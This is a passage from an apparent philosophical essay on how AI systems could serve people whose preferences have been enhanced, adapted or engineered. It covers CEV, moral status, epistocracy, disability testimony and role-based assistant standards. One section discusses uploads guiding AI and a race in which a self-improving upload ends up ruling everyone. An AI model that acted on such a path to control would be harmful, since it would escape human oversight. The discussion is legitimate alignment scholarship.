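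The rule depends on the warnings being narrow. If remote selves could veto ninety-nine of a hundred options, they would in effect be choosing the last one. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by requiring less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one. But before he finished the essay, he worried that the rules could make it too hard to improve on the programmers' starting point. He reclassified them as features a good future might have, so CEV's initial design might not include them.

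He is stricter about people than about AI. In everyday life, he says, a helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Mara is a person, so under this rule she could not override her neighbours on the grounds that their better selves would agree with her.

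### Regret after changing oneself

Yudkowsky treats Fred's wish to kill Steve as a medium-distance case because Fred cannot simply switch off his hatred to see how he would feel without it. He suspects that if self-modification were routine, the distance would be short, and people would view the regret Fred would feel after removing his hatred much as they view his regret on learning that the diamond was in box B.

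Giving the enhanced mind more weight seems right for some changes. Suppose pills that relieve jealousy were as common as aspirin, and a jealous man asked his AI to send his wife a vicious message. He knows that he will take a pill tonight and then be ashamed of what he wrote. Sending the message at once would help him about as little as handing Fred the wrong box would help Fred.

But being modified is different from learning a fact. When Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, he corrects a mistake by his own standards, because the diamond is there whatever he thinks. A modification can make somebody regret almost anything. After his implant, Omar may regret every holiday he ever took, and Lena, whose manipulators gave her a love of chess, may regret twenty years of sailing. Their regret shows that their earlier and later selves disagree, but not which is right.

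Fred's regret is persuasive because he already believes that hatred is no reason to kill, and already hopes to outgrow it. The modification removes something he himself objects to. Making such modifications routine would make their effects easier to explain, and so reduce the distance as Yudkowsky measures it. If everybody in town had taken Karl's drug, for example, they would all find the wish for a swimming pool easy to understand, but that wouldn't give the wish any more authority.

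### Enhanced people as evidence

An AI can ask Mara what she thinks, which it can't do with the imaginary people in CEV. Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that people should in principle defer to sincere enhanced beings, at least about moral status. He compares this to trusting mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, even though it seems absurd to him, because their mathematical judgement is better than his. He also draws on Michael Smith's view that a moral claim is true if perfectly rational and fully informed people would accept it. Enhanced people would be closer to that ideal than the rest of us, though they would still fall short of it.

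The comparison works best where Mara's advantage is in handling facts and arguments. If she says a planned dam will flood the school, her neighbours have good reason to listen. The comparison works less well if the drug has also changed what she cares about, because she could be excellent at mathematics and still have lost interest in her neighbours' welfare.

An AI could try to tell these effects apart. Suppose twenty people are evenly split over whether to build on the town's last meadow. They all take a drug that sharpens reasoning, and afterwards eighteen of them oppose building. They may have noticed a good argument, or the drug may have made them fonder of meadows. The AI could ask them to explain their reasons to people who haven't taken it. It could also give a similar group an implant that improves reasoning by a different route, and see whether they also come to oppose building.

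Suppose the AI starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. It expects the implant group to turn against building with a probability of 80 percent if the first group found a good argument, and 10 percent if the drug only changed the first group's tastes. If the implant group then stays evenly split, the probability that the first group found a good argument falls from 50 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent. The figures are invented, but the method shows why agreement among people who took the same drug is weak evidence by itself.

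Even real insight may not apply to everyone. People who choose a concentration drug may already care more than most about achievement, and better reasoning would then help them see what follows from that. Mara's preferences are good evidence of what her neighbours would want if they started with values like hers.

### Whether enhanced people would matter more

Suppose Mara and a neighbour have equally bad headaches and there is one tablet left. Her better judgement is irrelevant to who should get it. She has a stronger claim only if her suffering matters more than his, which would require her to have a higher moral status than an ordinary person.

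The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhanced minds could have a higher moral status than ordinary people. On the view he favours, a being is a person if it can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. Once a being passes this threshold, doing these things better doesn't raise its status. This explains why a brilliant judge and a slow-witted one have the same moral status. In a reply to David DeGrazia, Buchanan allowed that vastly superior beings might be more admirable than we are, but denied that this would raise their status.

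Shelly Kagan rejects the threshold. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, he holds that the interests of a being with higher status should count for more, and that status depends partly on psychological capacities, which could exceed the human range. If both headaches have intensity 5 and Mara's status is 1.5 times her neighbour's, her headache counts as 7.5 and his as 5, so she gets the tablet.

Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". They distinguish it from a "super-beneficiary", which gets much more well-being than a human from the same resources. A super-beneficiary would have a claim to those resources because it would benefit more from them, even if its moral status were the same as everyone else's.

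Buchanan regards persons as inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for the greater good, and it is hard to see how any moral status could be higher. Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests that the prospect of enhancement can help us understand what makes people inviolable. As Agar reports his view, inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person to prevent a huge number of deaths. If preventing a million deaths would justify killing an ordinary person, killing an enhanced person might be justified only if it prevented ten million.

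Agar adds that the threshold may be weaker than Buchanan thinks. A language school puts students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but moves a student who improves enough up to the advanced one. Similarly, moderate differences in reasoning, including all those among present-day humans, might not affect moral status even if a much larger difference would.

Nobody can say what would qualify a being for the higher class. Agar thinks this is unsurprising, because if the qualification is a mental capacity, beings who lack it will struggle to understand it. He offers an inductive argument instead. We already recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since there is no limit to how far reasoning could improve, he thinks there is probably at least one further level. He considers this argument stronger than the case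 for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which extrapolates from a single planet.

Three levels are still a very small sample, and persons drew up the list with themselves at the top. Each step up also adds a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then accountability, but greater reasoning ability wouldn't necessarily add another. Agar would defer to enhanced beings on the question, but they would be judging their own claim to better treatment.

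Agar thinks it would be wrong to create such beings, whom he calls "post-persons", because even if they always behaved morally, they might be entitled to use ordinary people in lethal medical experiments, as researchers use monkeys. Douglas (2012) replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that monkeys do badly partly because people mistreat them, and Agar's post-persons would never mistreat us. Douglas adds that morality might require post-persons to compensate ordinary people for any harm, and that the value of post-persons' own lives could justify creating them. The arrival of human persons may have been bad for other animals, but it isn't obvious that a god would have been wrong to create us.

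An AI might not have to resolve all this before dividing resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 percent to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For somebody who wants the greatest total well-being, this is 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. The same split could work for super-patients. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the harder problem is stopping the stronger side from later taking the rest.

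Higher status would get Mara more of the tablets, but like ordinary moral status it would not entitle her to run anybody else's life.

### Whether better judgement confers authority

Societies already let some people make decisions for others who understand less. A court may stop a man with a severe cognitive disability from signing a contract that would ruin him. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that if most people became much cleverer, the same reasoning would let them restrict the liberties of the unenhanced minority for its own good.

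The argument is strongest where competence depends on how demanding the world is. An enhanced majority might design mortgages and tax forms for minds like their own, which unenhanced people would then fail to understand. Under the English capacity test, most unenhanced people would still be treated as competent, because a finding of incapacity also requires an impairment of the mind or brain. But an enhanced majority might come to count an ordinary mind as impaired.

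Liberals can reply that paternalism is for people who fall below a minimum standard, and that someone can be less clever than their neighbours without falling below it. A grandmaster has no right to manage an average chess player's savings. This reply works as long as the standard stays fixed. If the majority's own inventions keep raising it, the better remedy is to make the choices easier, for instance with an AI that can explain a mortgage in plain words.

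Mill favoured a milder inequality, in which almost everyone would have a vote and educated people would have several, but never enough to outvote the rest of the community together. An AI could likewise give Mara's preferences extra weight, but never enough to outweigh everyone else's combined.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that they should have authority over everyone else, and he calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The inference needs a further principle that connects knowledge with power.

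Estlund holds that expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argues that extra votes for economists or college graduates would fail this test, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that such people would govern better. Mara's neighbours might likewise accept that she reasons better but suspect that the drug changed her priorities, or that she will favour policies that suit people who can concentrate for ten hours.

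Caplan points out that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agrees in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), but says that some bosses are legitimate and that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point about numbers, since being outnumbered doesn't make Mara wrong. But equal votes can be justified without assuming that the majority is wise, on the grounds that nobody has shown the others why Mara should have more.

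The philosopher Jason Brennan defends "epistocracy", or rule by the well-informed and rational. As Caplan describes the case in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy by arguing that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, rather than that expertise entitles anyone to it. That might justify excluding some of Mara's neighbours, but it gives her no advantage over the competent ones unless her enhancement raises the standard of competence, as Wikler fears.

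Rule by enhanced people could also produce worse results. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the available options may depend on who is choosing, so experts might pick the best option from a bad set while others pick a merely decent option from a better set. If Mara alone chose the town's recycling scheme, her resentful neighbours might ignore it, and a clumsier scheme they had chosen together would lead to more recycling.

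Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* explains that obeying an expert helps people only if working out what she requires is easier than working out what to do for themselves. In a society with many different outlooks, people may also have reason to trust different experts, in which case no single expert has authority over all of them. Mara's neighbours would face both problems if several enhanced people disagreed and none of them could explain why.

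An AI can use Mara's abilities without giving her authority over her neighbours. It can give her predictions more weight than theirs where she has a record of being right, and count everyone's views equally on what the town should aim for. Predictions and aims are sometimes hard to separate, but a town can rely on an engineer to judge whether a dam will hold and still decide together whether it wants a lake.

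### Uploads as guides for AI

Some people would give enhanced humans the much larger job of guiding or even replacing superintelligent AI. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with a person whose brain has been scanned and run as software at high speed. The upload would be far more capable than the original, but would probably still care about her. The essay treats this as proof that a more intelligent agent can be loyal to a less intelligent one, and suggests that uploading may be essentially the only way to achieve such loyalty.

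According to the essay, a typical upload would probably care at least a little about its original, and some uploads would be almost perfectly devoted. But torture could turn an upload against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. The two would also diverge without countermeasures, so the upload would have to keep studying the original to remember what she wanted.

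Nobody can scan a human brain in this way, so the essay proposes building the upload gradually. Developers would train a new AI system to predict one person's actions from recordings of her brain activity. The first recordings would be recent enough to make this easy, but developers would then supply older and older ones, so that the system had to learn how she makes decisions rather than just detect what she had already decided. Predicting someone accurately may take more intelligence than being her, so training could produce a clever predictor with aims of its own. The essay treats this danger as a difficult but fairly ordinary problem in machine learning.

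RogerDearnaley, who proposed anchoring AI to evolved human values, thinks it is dangerous to trust uploads with such power. In *3. Uploading*, he argues that people confuse having human desires with caring about other people's. Stalin, for example, had human desires but did not care about other people's. Humans need locks and police because they are not reliably devoted to one another's welfare. An upload would be no more devoted than the person it came from, and it could copy itself, run faster and upgrade its own mind.

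He expects a race in which the upload that improves itself fastest ends up ruling everyone, including the other uploads. Someone who raised their IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against a tyrant with an IQ of 10,000. He concludes that uploading can't be safe until people have well-aligned AI, acting as a legal system at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. One reader suggested editing and monitoring an upload until it was trustworthy, but admitted this would mean enslaving a humanlike mind.

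The two positions are closer than they seem. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims only that an upload can serve its own original, and rejects the idea of aligning AI with "human values" in general. RogerDearnaley would object that everybody else would have to live with the result. The essay anticipates a world of many competing uploads, and he expects one of them to win. If he is right, choosing whom to upload first would settle whose preferences count, and Mara's intelligence would be no reason to choose her. But his own solution also requires somebody to decide whose wants his well-aligned AI should serve.

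### Which improved self to follow

CEV avoids putting one enhanced person in charge by consulting an improved version of everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single improved version of a person to consult. He criticises the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value.

He imagines giving himself all the relevant information, which might take a brain the size of a galaxy. The resulting "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. The present Joe would rather have puppies playing in the grass, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or the process may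 have turned him into an alien.

If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written in one line of its program, engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the line hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such line, and that their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values. On this view, a person's real values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test it by asking whether it preserved them.

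The values a person ends up with may also depend on how they were changed. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. An AI trying to work out what he would value with full information would have to decide whether that information includes the novel.

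Carlsmith looks for a neutral way to choose between procedures and finds problems with each candidate:

- **The facts alone.** They don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether empathy is a better guide than detachment.
- **The person's present views about how to improve.** These may conflict or be mistaken, and some people would choose a procedure that kept them permanently ignorant.
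- **The improved person's views.** This is circular, because almost any procedure can produce someone who approves of it. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may say that he has finally seen the light.

One reply is that different procedures might lead to similar values. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that even partial agreement would be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly confident that those would be mistakes. CEV relies on such agreement and leaves options open where it is missing. But Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. The programmers' choice of starting definition could still decide which result people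 get.

Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers. He would trust a version of himself who had seen more of the world but was still recognisable, and would trust it less as it became harder to understand. He would still have to decide which versions to listen to. If Mara could take one drug that increased her empathy or another that made her more dispassionate, each resulting version of her could recommend the drug that produced her. An AI could tell Mara what both versions would want, but her present self would have to choose between them.

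## Serving interests when preferences have been adapted or engineered

Mara's AI could also ask what would be good for her instead of comparing what her possible selves want. A person's interests are whatever makes her life go better, and many philosophers think these can differ from her preferences. This gives an AI a way to handle Karl's drug, because making Ines want a swimming pool doesn't make a pool any better for her. But the AI then needs some other way to find out what is good for people, and outsiders who thought they knew have often been wrong.

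### The fox and the widows

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a reissue of work from 1983, uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. By that standard, a fence around the vine would not harm the fox, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he believes he can't have them, so his indifference does little to justify the fence. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that they have shrunk or shifted to fit a person's options.

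On Elster's account, as on the historical tests of autonomy, a preference is faulty because of how it arose. Begon (2015) explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that the fox changes his mind without noticing why. If he had admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for a sweeter fruit that hung lower, his new preference would not be adaptive in this sense.

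The economist Amartya Sen found a real case of adapted preferences in 1944 figures from India, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers, yet only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers. The women were used to eating last and expected little. An AI that assigned doctors based on how satisfied people were with their health would have sent most of the doctors to the widowers.

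### Judging by what people are able to do

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees with Elster. She thinks an adapted preference is a problem only if it is for something people should not, other things being equal, prefer. Most children who dream of being the world's best basketball player, for example, give up the dream without ever deciding to, and nobody distrusts the careers they choose instead.

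Nussbaum judges preferences against a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as being well nourished, healthy and safe from assault, reasoning about one's own life, and forming emotional attachments. When society decides what it owes people, a preference for going without one of these doesn't count if the person has grown used to lacking it, but an equally unreflective preference for having it does. Her example is a set of educational videos for self-employed women in India. Nobody would call the videos progress if they taught women to hide indoors and accept beatings, so she concludes that they are good because of the preferences they lead to.

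Capability views differ from objective-list theories, which hold that things like knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better whatever the person thinks of them. A capability theorist who lists sexual satisfaction wants people to have the opportunity for it and does not object if a monk declines it. An objective-list theorist who lists it too would say the monk's life lacks something good, even if he has gained something better.

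Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection. Begon points out that this risks being circular, since a person's opinion about the list counts only if she already values what is on it.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development policy, worries that the usual definitions also insult poor women by treating them as unable to think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it was formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and we would expect the person to give it up in better ones. Someone with such a preference isn't necessarily irrational. A widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may be relying on them to support her later. If nothing else in her situation is likely to change,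 that could be her best choice. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further, arguing that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing.

Khader's last condition also allows the outsider's diagnosis to be proved wrong. It is wrong if the woman's circumstances improve and her preference stays the same.

Begon separates two complaints that critics tend to conflate. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, like the fox's, or to what people are entitled to. The widow's preference could be a good guide to her own interests, given her circumstances, and still be no reason to spend less on widows' health. For Begon, a preference is unreliable in this second way if the person formed it without having the central capabilities. To avoid this problem, the person only needs to have had the chance to use those capabilities, not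 to value them, so Begon's account avoids Nussbaum's circle.

An AI could apply this distinction. If it were the widow's assistant, it would help her feed her children first, as she asks, but if it were dividing a region's health budget, it would go by her weight, not her report that she is satisfied.

### When outsiders mistake a good life for resignation

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks accounts like Nussbaum's misjudge disabled people. If being blind or unable to walk means lacking a central capability, a blind woman who likes her life as it is has an adaptive preference, and others may disregard what she says about it. She defends what she calls the "mere-difference" view in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* and elsewhere. On this view, a physical disability makes someone different from most people but does not by itself make them worse off.

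She notes that people once found it obvious that being gay was worse than being straight, and could have dismissed a happy gay man's testimony as adaptation. Since the argument works equally well against him, it should not persuade anyone to dismiss a happy wheelchair user's testimony.

Lisa Iezzoni and her colleagues surveyed 714 practising US physicians. More than 80 percent thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Doctors share views on patients with disability* (2021). The abstract of the survey paper, *Physicians' perceptions of people with disability and their health* (2021), reports that only 40.7 percent were very confident they could give disabled patients equally good care.

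Many disabled people disagree with doctors about how good their lives are. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*, and 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Both satisfied and dissatisfied respondents linked their quality of life to a balance between body, mind and spirit and to their relationships with others. *Surrogate Wars* cites a comparison in which 92 percent of people with severe spinal cord injuries were glad to be alive, while only 18 percent of the medical professionals asked could imagine being glad to be alive after such an injury.

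People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, yet in a survey of 65 of them described in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72 percent said they were happy. In a separate study, researchers questioned 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life. How disabled they were in 2007 was unrelated to how they rated their lives in 2013. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviews the wider literature and reports that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume.

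These numbers leave out people who are too ill or too unhappy to answer surveys, and 58 percent of the 65 locked-in patients said they would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. A person could also truthfully say both that life with a disability is good and that life was better before it. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, followed people over time and estimated that those who become disabled regain roughly 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they lose, depending on how severe the disability is. Somebody who fell from 8 to 5 on a ten-point scale would climb back to about 6 or 6.5.

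Results also vary widely from person to person. In a Saudi survey of people with physical disabilities, reported in *Moving toward wellbeing*, about 45 percent rated their quality of life as good or very good and about 25 percent as poor or very poor.

*What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) examines which claims such testimony can support. A deaf woman, Anita, is the best authority on whether she is happy and values being deaf. If she was born deaf, she is less able to say that she would have been no happier with hearing, just as Marsh cannot be sure that he would have enjoyed life less as a lawyer in Australia. And no one can speak for all disabled people. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has brittle bones and says that no amount of wisdom or love that comes from living with the disorder makes the disorder itself good.

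Marsh also thinks Barnes's comparison with gay people proves less than she hopes. A sceptic can answer that being gay is no worse than being straight, so there is nothing to explain away. Barnes trusts minorities because majorities have so often misjudged them, but that reason would also apply to hermits who say they are no worse off for not wanting other people's company. Many people want to resist that conclusion, but Marsh has not found a convincing argument that the hermits are mistaken.

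He nevertheless favours trusting disabled people's assessments of their own lives, partly because doubting only theirs would be inconsistent. If ordinary psychological adaptation makes disabled people overrate their lives, it presumably makes everybody else overrate theirs, since the same processes operate in all of us. Doubting disabled people is also morally risky, because a sceptic who is wrong has hurt and disrespected people who were telling the truth.

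### Judging modified people from outside

If an unmodified person feels sure that an upload's life must be bleak, her horror is weak evidence, because she is in much the same position as the doctors in Iezzoni's survey. Many modified people would be better witnesses than Anita because they remember life before the change and can compare, though someone whose parents had her embryo edited would have no earlier life to compare with.

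A modified person's earlier opinions may be no better a guide to her current interests than a stranger's. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* warns that relatives who speak for a patient can misjudge her well-being even when they know her old values well, because she may judge her life by different standards since the injury. They may also overlook her moment-to-moment feelings, which can be pleasant even if she would rate her life as a whole poorly.

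However, paralysis changes what a person can do and mostly leaves her to judge the result for herself, whereas an implant can change her judgement directly. A company could tune an implant until its wearers called themselves happy, and nobody did anything like that to the locked-in patients.

One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether a person's satisfaction still varies with what happens to her. Among the locked-in patients, 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships, but 40 percent were dissatisfied with their social participation. The Saudi respondents rated their relationships 66 out of 100 on average and their surroundings only 46. Both groups were still noticing what was wrong with their lives. If an implant's wearer rates every part of her life nine out of ten, even on days when she is ill and alone, an AI can no longer use her ratings to tell whether anything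 is wrong. She may really feel wonderful, and that is worth something, but she could be going hungry and still give the same ratings.

When people rate their own lives differently from how others rate them, the gap can support opposite conclusions. Adults with Down syndrome rate their quality of life higher than their carers do. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* suggests that the adults may have had too few experiences to compare it with, and that the carers may be comparing it with their own lives. The first explanation is a reason to doubt the adults' ratings and the second a reason to doubt the carers', and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which is right.

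### Minds that want only fourteen stars

As an extreme case of contentment, Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a certain red button at least once. If well-being means getting what one wants, these minds have superb lives that require almost no resources. An AI that maximised satisfied preferences would have reason to make as many of them as it could.

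Some philosophers would disqualify a digital mind's engineered wish to have a button pressed as unreasonable, like a man's wish to spend his life counting blades of grass. Others count a wish only if the person also endorses it, or if satisfying it brings joy. Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could meet most of these conditions. A digital mind could love its button, want to love it, and feel delight when somebody presses it. It could even have humanlike wishes for friendship and knowledge that a virtual world could satisfy with few resources.

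The same shortcut is available with people who already exist. Suppose Rosa is housebound and lonely, and her AI can either pay for weekly visits or adjust an implant so that she prefers solitude. It scores how well her wishes about company are met, from 0 to 10, and subtracts one point for every £500 it spends, because the money could have helped someone else:

| | Cost | Net score by her wishes now | Net score by her wishes afterwards |
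|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | £3,000 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Adjusting the implant | £100 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| Doing nothing | £0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that judges each option by the wishes Rosa will have afterwards will adjust her implant so that she prefers solitude. If it judges by her current wishes instead, it will pay for the visits, but this rule protects her only until somebody changes those wishes. If her care company has already adjusted the implant to save money, Rosa will now prefer solitude, and the AI will cancel the visits.

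### Whether asking first is enough

The AI could ask Rosa before changing anything. If visits are available and she still chooses the adjustment, perhaps because she is tired of waiting for the doorbell, her consent seems to be enough. She is using the implant to get rid of a want she would rather not have, as other people use appetite suppressants.

Her consent carries less weight if the only alternative is to stay lonely. She would be giving up company because she can't have it, much as the fox gave up the grapes, except that she would know why. Her choice might still be sensible, as the widow's was. To judge how much weight to give her consent, the AI could ask whether she would choose the same if the visits were free, and arrange some visits before she decides.

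Even if Rosa's consent is good, it covers only her. Suppose fifty people in her town are lonely, the council refuses to fund visits, and forty of them accept the adjustment. In a later survey, only ten residents would say they want company, and the council could use that result to justify its refusal. In Begon's terms, the forty may have chosen well for themselves, but their new contentment doesn't show what the town owes its lonely residents.

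New minds cannot consent to anything before they exist, but their makers can give them preferences that guarantee their consent later, for instance to an arrangement that favours humans. Shulman and Bostrom offer two reasons why this may be less objectionable than designing a child's character. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. A designed child might also have deeper inclinations that her parents' design frustrates, whereas engineers might build a digital mind without such inner conflict.

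The first reason shows that programmers must choose the mind's preferences, but they could choose ones that suit the mind more than its owners. The second removes a source of suffering, but it also removes the part of the mind that might have objected, so the mind's agreement is even weaker evidence that the arrangement is fair.

Replacing preferences with a list of objective goods would exclude button-pressing, but designers could still take shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which engineers could assemble in the most efficient form. Some philosophers hold that a being flourishes by fulfilling its essential nature. If its creator's intentions can define that nature, as Shulman and Bostrom allow, a mind made to press buttons flourishes by pressing them.

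### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences out of values, reasons and social norms. Preferences are therefore evidence of what people care about, and an AI that treats them as the goal confuses the two. When a person's values really change, through drift, deliberate effort or an oppressive environment, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. An AI then cannot determine from the preferences alone which set to serve.

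"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It puts the user's lasting values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf.

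Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so they are applying a standard for assistants rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

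The standards should come from negotiation among everyone with a stake in the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a demanding version from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which the rules must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The result can differ from a majority vote. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. If people cannot agree, each group can run its own system, provided it hardly affects outsiders. For systems that do affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least agree on minimum safety rules.

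A good assistant would not secretly adjust Rosa's implant, however well that scored, because doing so would manipulate her. The Dutch patient's AI could follow a standard for money managers that requires delaying large transfers while a client is manic. Neither system has to work out which preferences are truly the person's own.

The same question arises when a person's preferences have already been changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but concede it is not obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. If Rosa's care company has made her prefer solitude, her assistant must still decide whether respecting her values means leaving her alone.

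### Needs that nobody has had before

Someone has to write the list of interests, or the standards for each role, for people whose needs are new. A list made for human bodies includes food, which an upload would not need. An upload might instead need reliable electricity and protection from unwanted copying and from being paused for a decade.

The disability research gives one reason to let such people write much of the list themselves. According to *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions*, an Australian study, people with a disability generally put more weight on safety, self-care, control and independence than on vision, hearing and mobility, and their rankings differ from those of people without a disability. Unmodified authors might likewise focus on an upload's lack of a body and overlook who has the power to shut the upload down.

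Begon shows how a list of capabilities can be flexible. She thinks people can have the capability to use their senses without having all five, so most deaf people have it. But they often lack education or work, because other people designed these for the hearing. Chronic pain is different, since no change in society would remove it. Her view implies that if society stopped excluding deaf people, justice would not entitle them to a cure for deafness, which she admits may seem callous.

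She also thinks the list should change as technology changes what people can reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century villager who was satisfied with poor health had a reliable preference, while one of Sen's widows, in similar health and just as satisfied, did not, because by her time people were entitled to better. This has an awkward result for enhancement. If most people took Mara's drug and came to regard ten hours of concentration as part of a decent life, her neighbours' satisfaction with their ordinary minds would stop counting as evidence of what people are owed, although nothing about them had changed. Under Begon's rule, their rejection of longer concentration would count only if they had had the opportunity to have it. An offer of the drug might be enough, but if they must experience its effects, they would have to modify themselves before their preference against modification counted.

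### Who takes part in the agreement

An agreement's fairness depends on who takes part and the conditions under which they reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish standards for their assistants, but the companies wrote them, and most of the people the assistants affect had no part in writing them.

Modification makes the problem harder because someone can alter the parties to a negotiation. If Karl drugs Ines and Jo before the town negotiates, everyone will find a pool reasonable. As with equal counting, leaving Ines and Jo out would harm them again, so it would be better to bar Karl from relying on the agreement, though someone would still have to establish what he did.

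Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using hypothetical agreement where real negotiation is impractical, and this could include minds that don't exist yet. But a mind built to want fourteen stars would agree to nearly anything. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that if the parties simply bargain for their own advantage, the result comes close to "might makes right", with no protection for those who have little to bargain with. Scanlon's version does better because it depends on what a person could reasonably reject, and she could have good grounds for rejecting an arrangement even if someone has made her unable to mind it.

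### Keeping paternalism in check

Any AI that serves interests may end up overruling people for their own good. Capability theorists would partly guard against this by guaranteeing people opportunities and letting them decline. Begon notes that most of these theorists think forcing someone to use a capability would either backfire or violate her autonomy. An AI following this approach could use the list to decide what it must offer Rosa and let her decide what to accept.

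The safeguard also fits the evidence from disability. Marsh observes that an overly positive view of disability could deprive disabled people of resources they need. An AI can avoid this by believing what a modified person says about her own life without treating her contentment as a reason to withdraw help. If it is wrong about her, she will have had some offers of help she didn't need, which is a smaller harm than a treatment she didn't want.

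Offering an opportunity works less well when the modification has removed the wish for it. Rosa's AI can offer her a visit every week, and she will say no each time. The offer gives her a real opportunity only if she is able to want the visit, which might mean turning the implant back for a few days, with her permission, and asking again. If she refuses that too, the AI would have to respect her refusal unless it could tell that the refusal came from the implant rather than from her.

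## Telling an altered preference from a person's own

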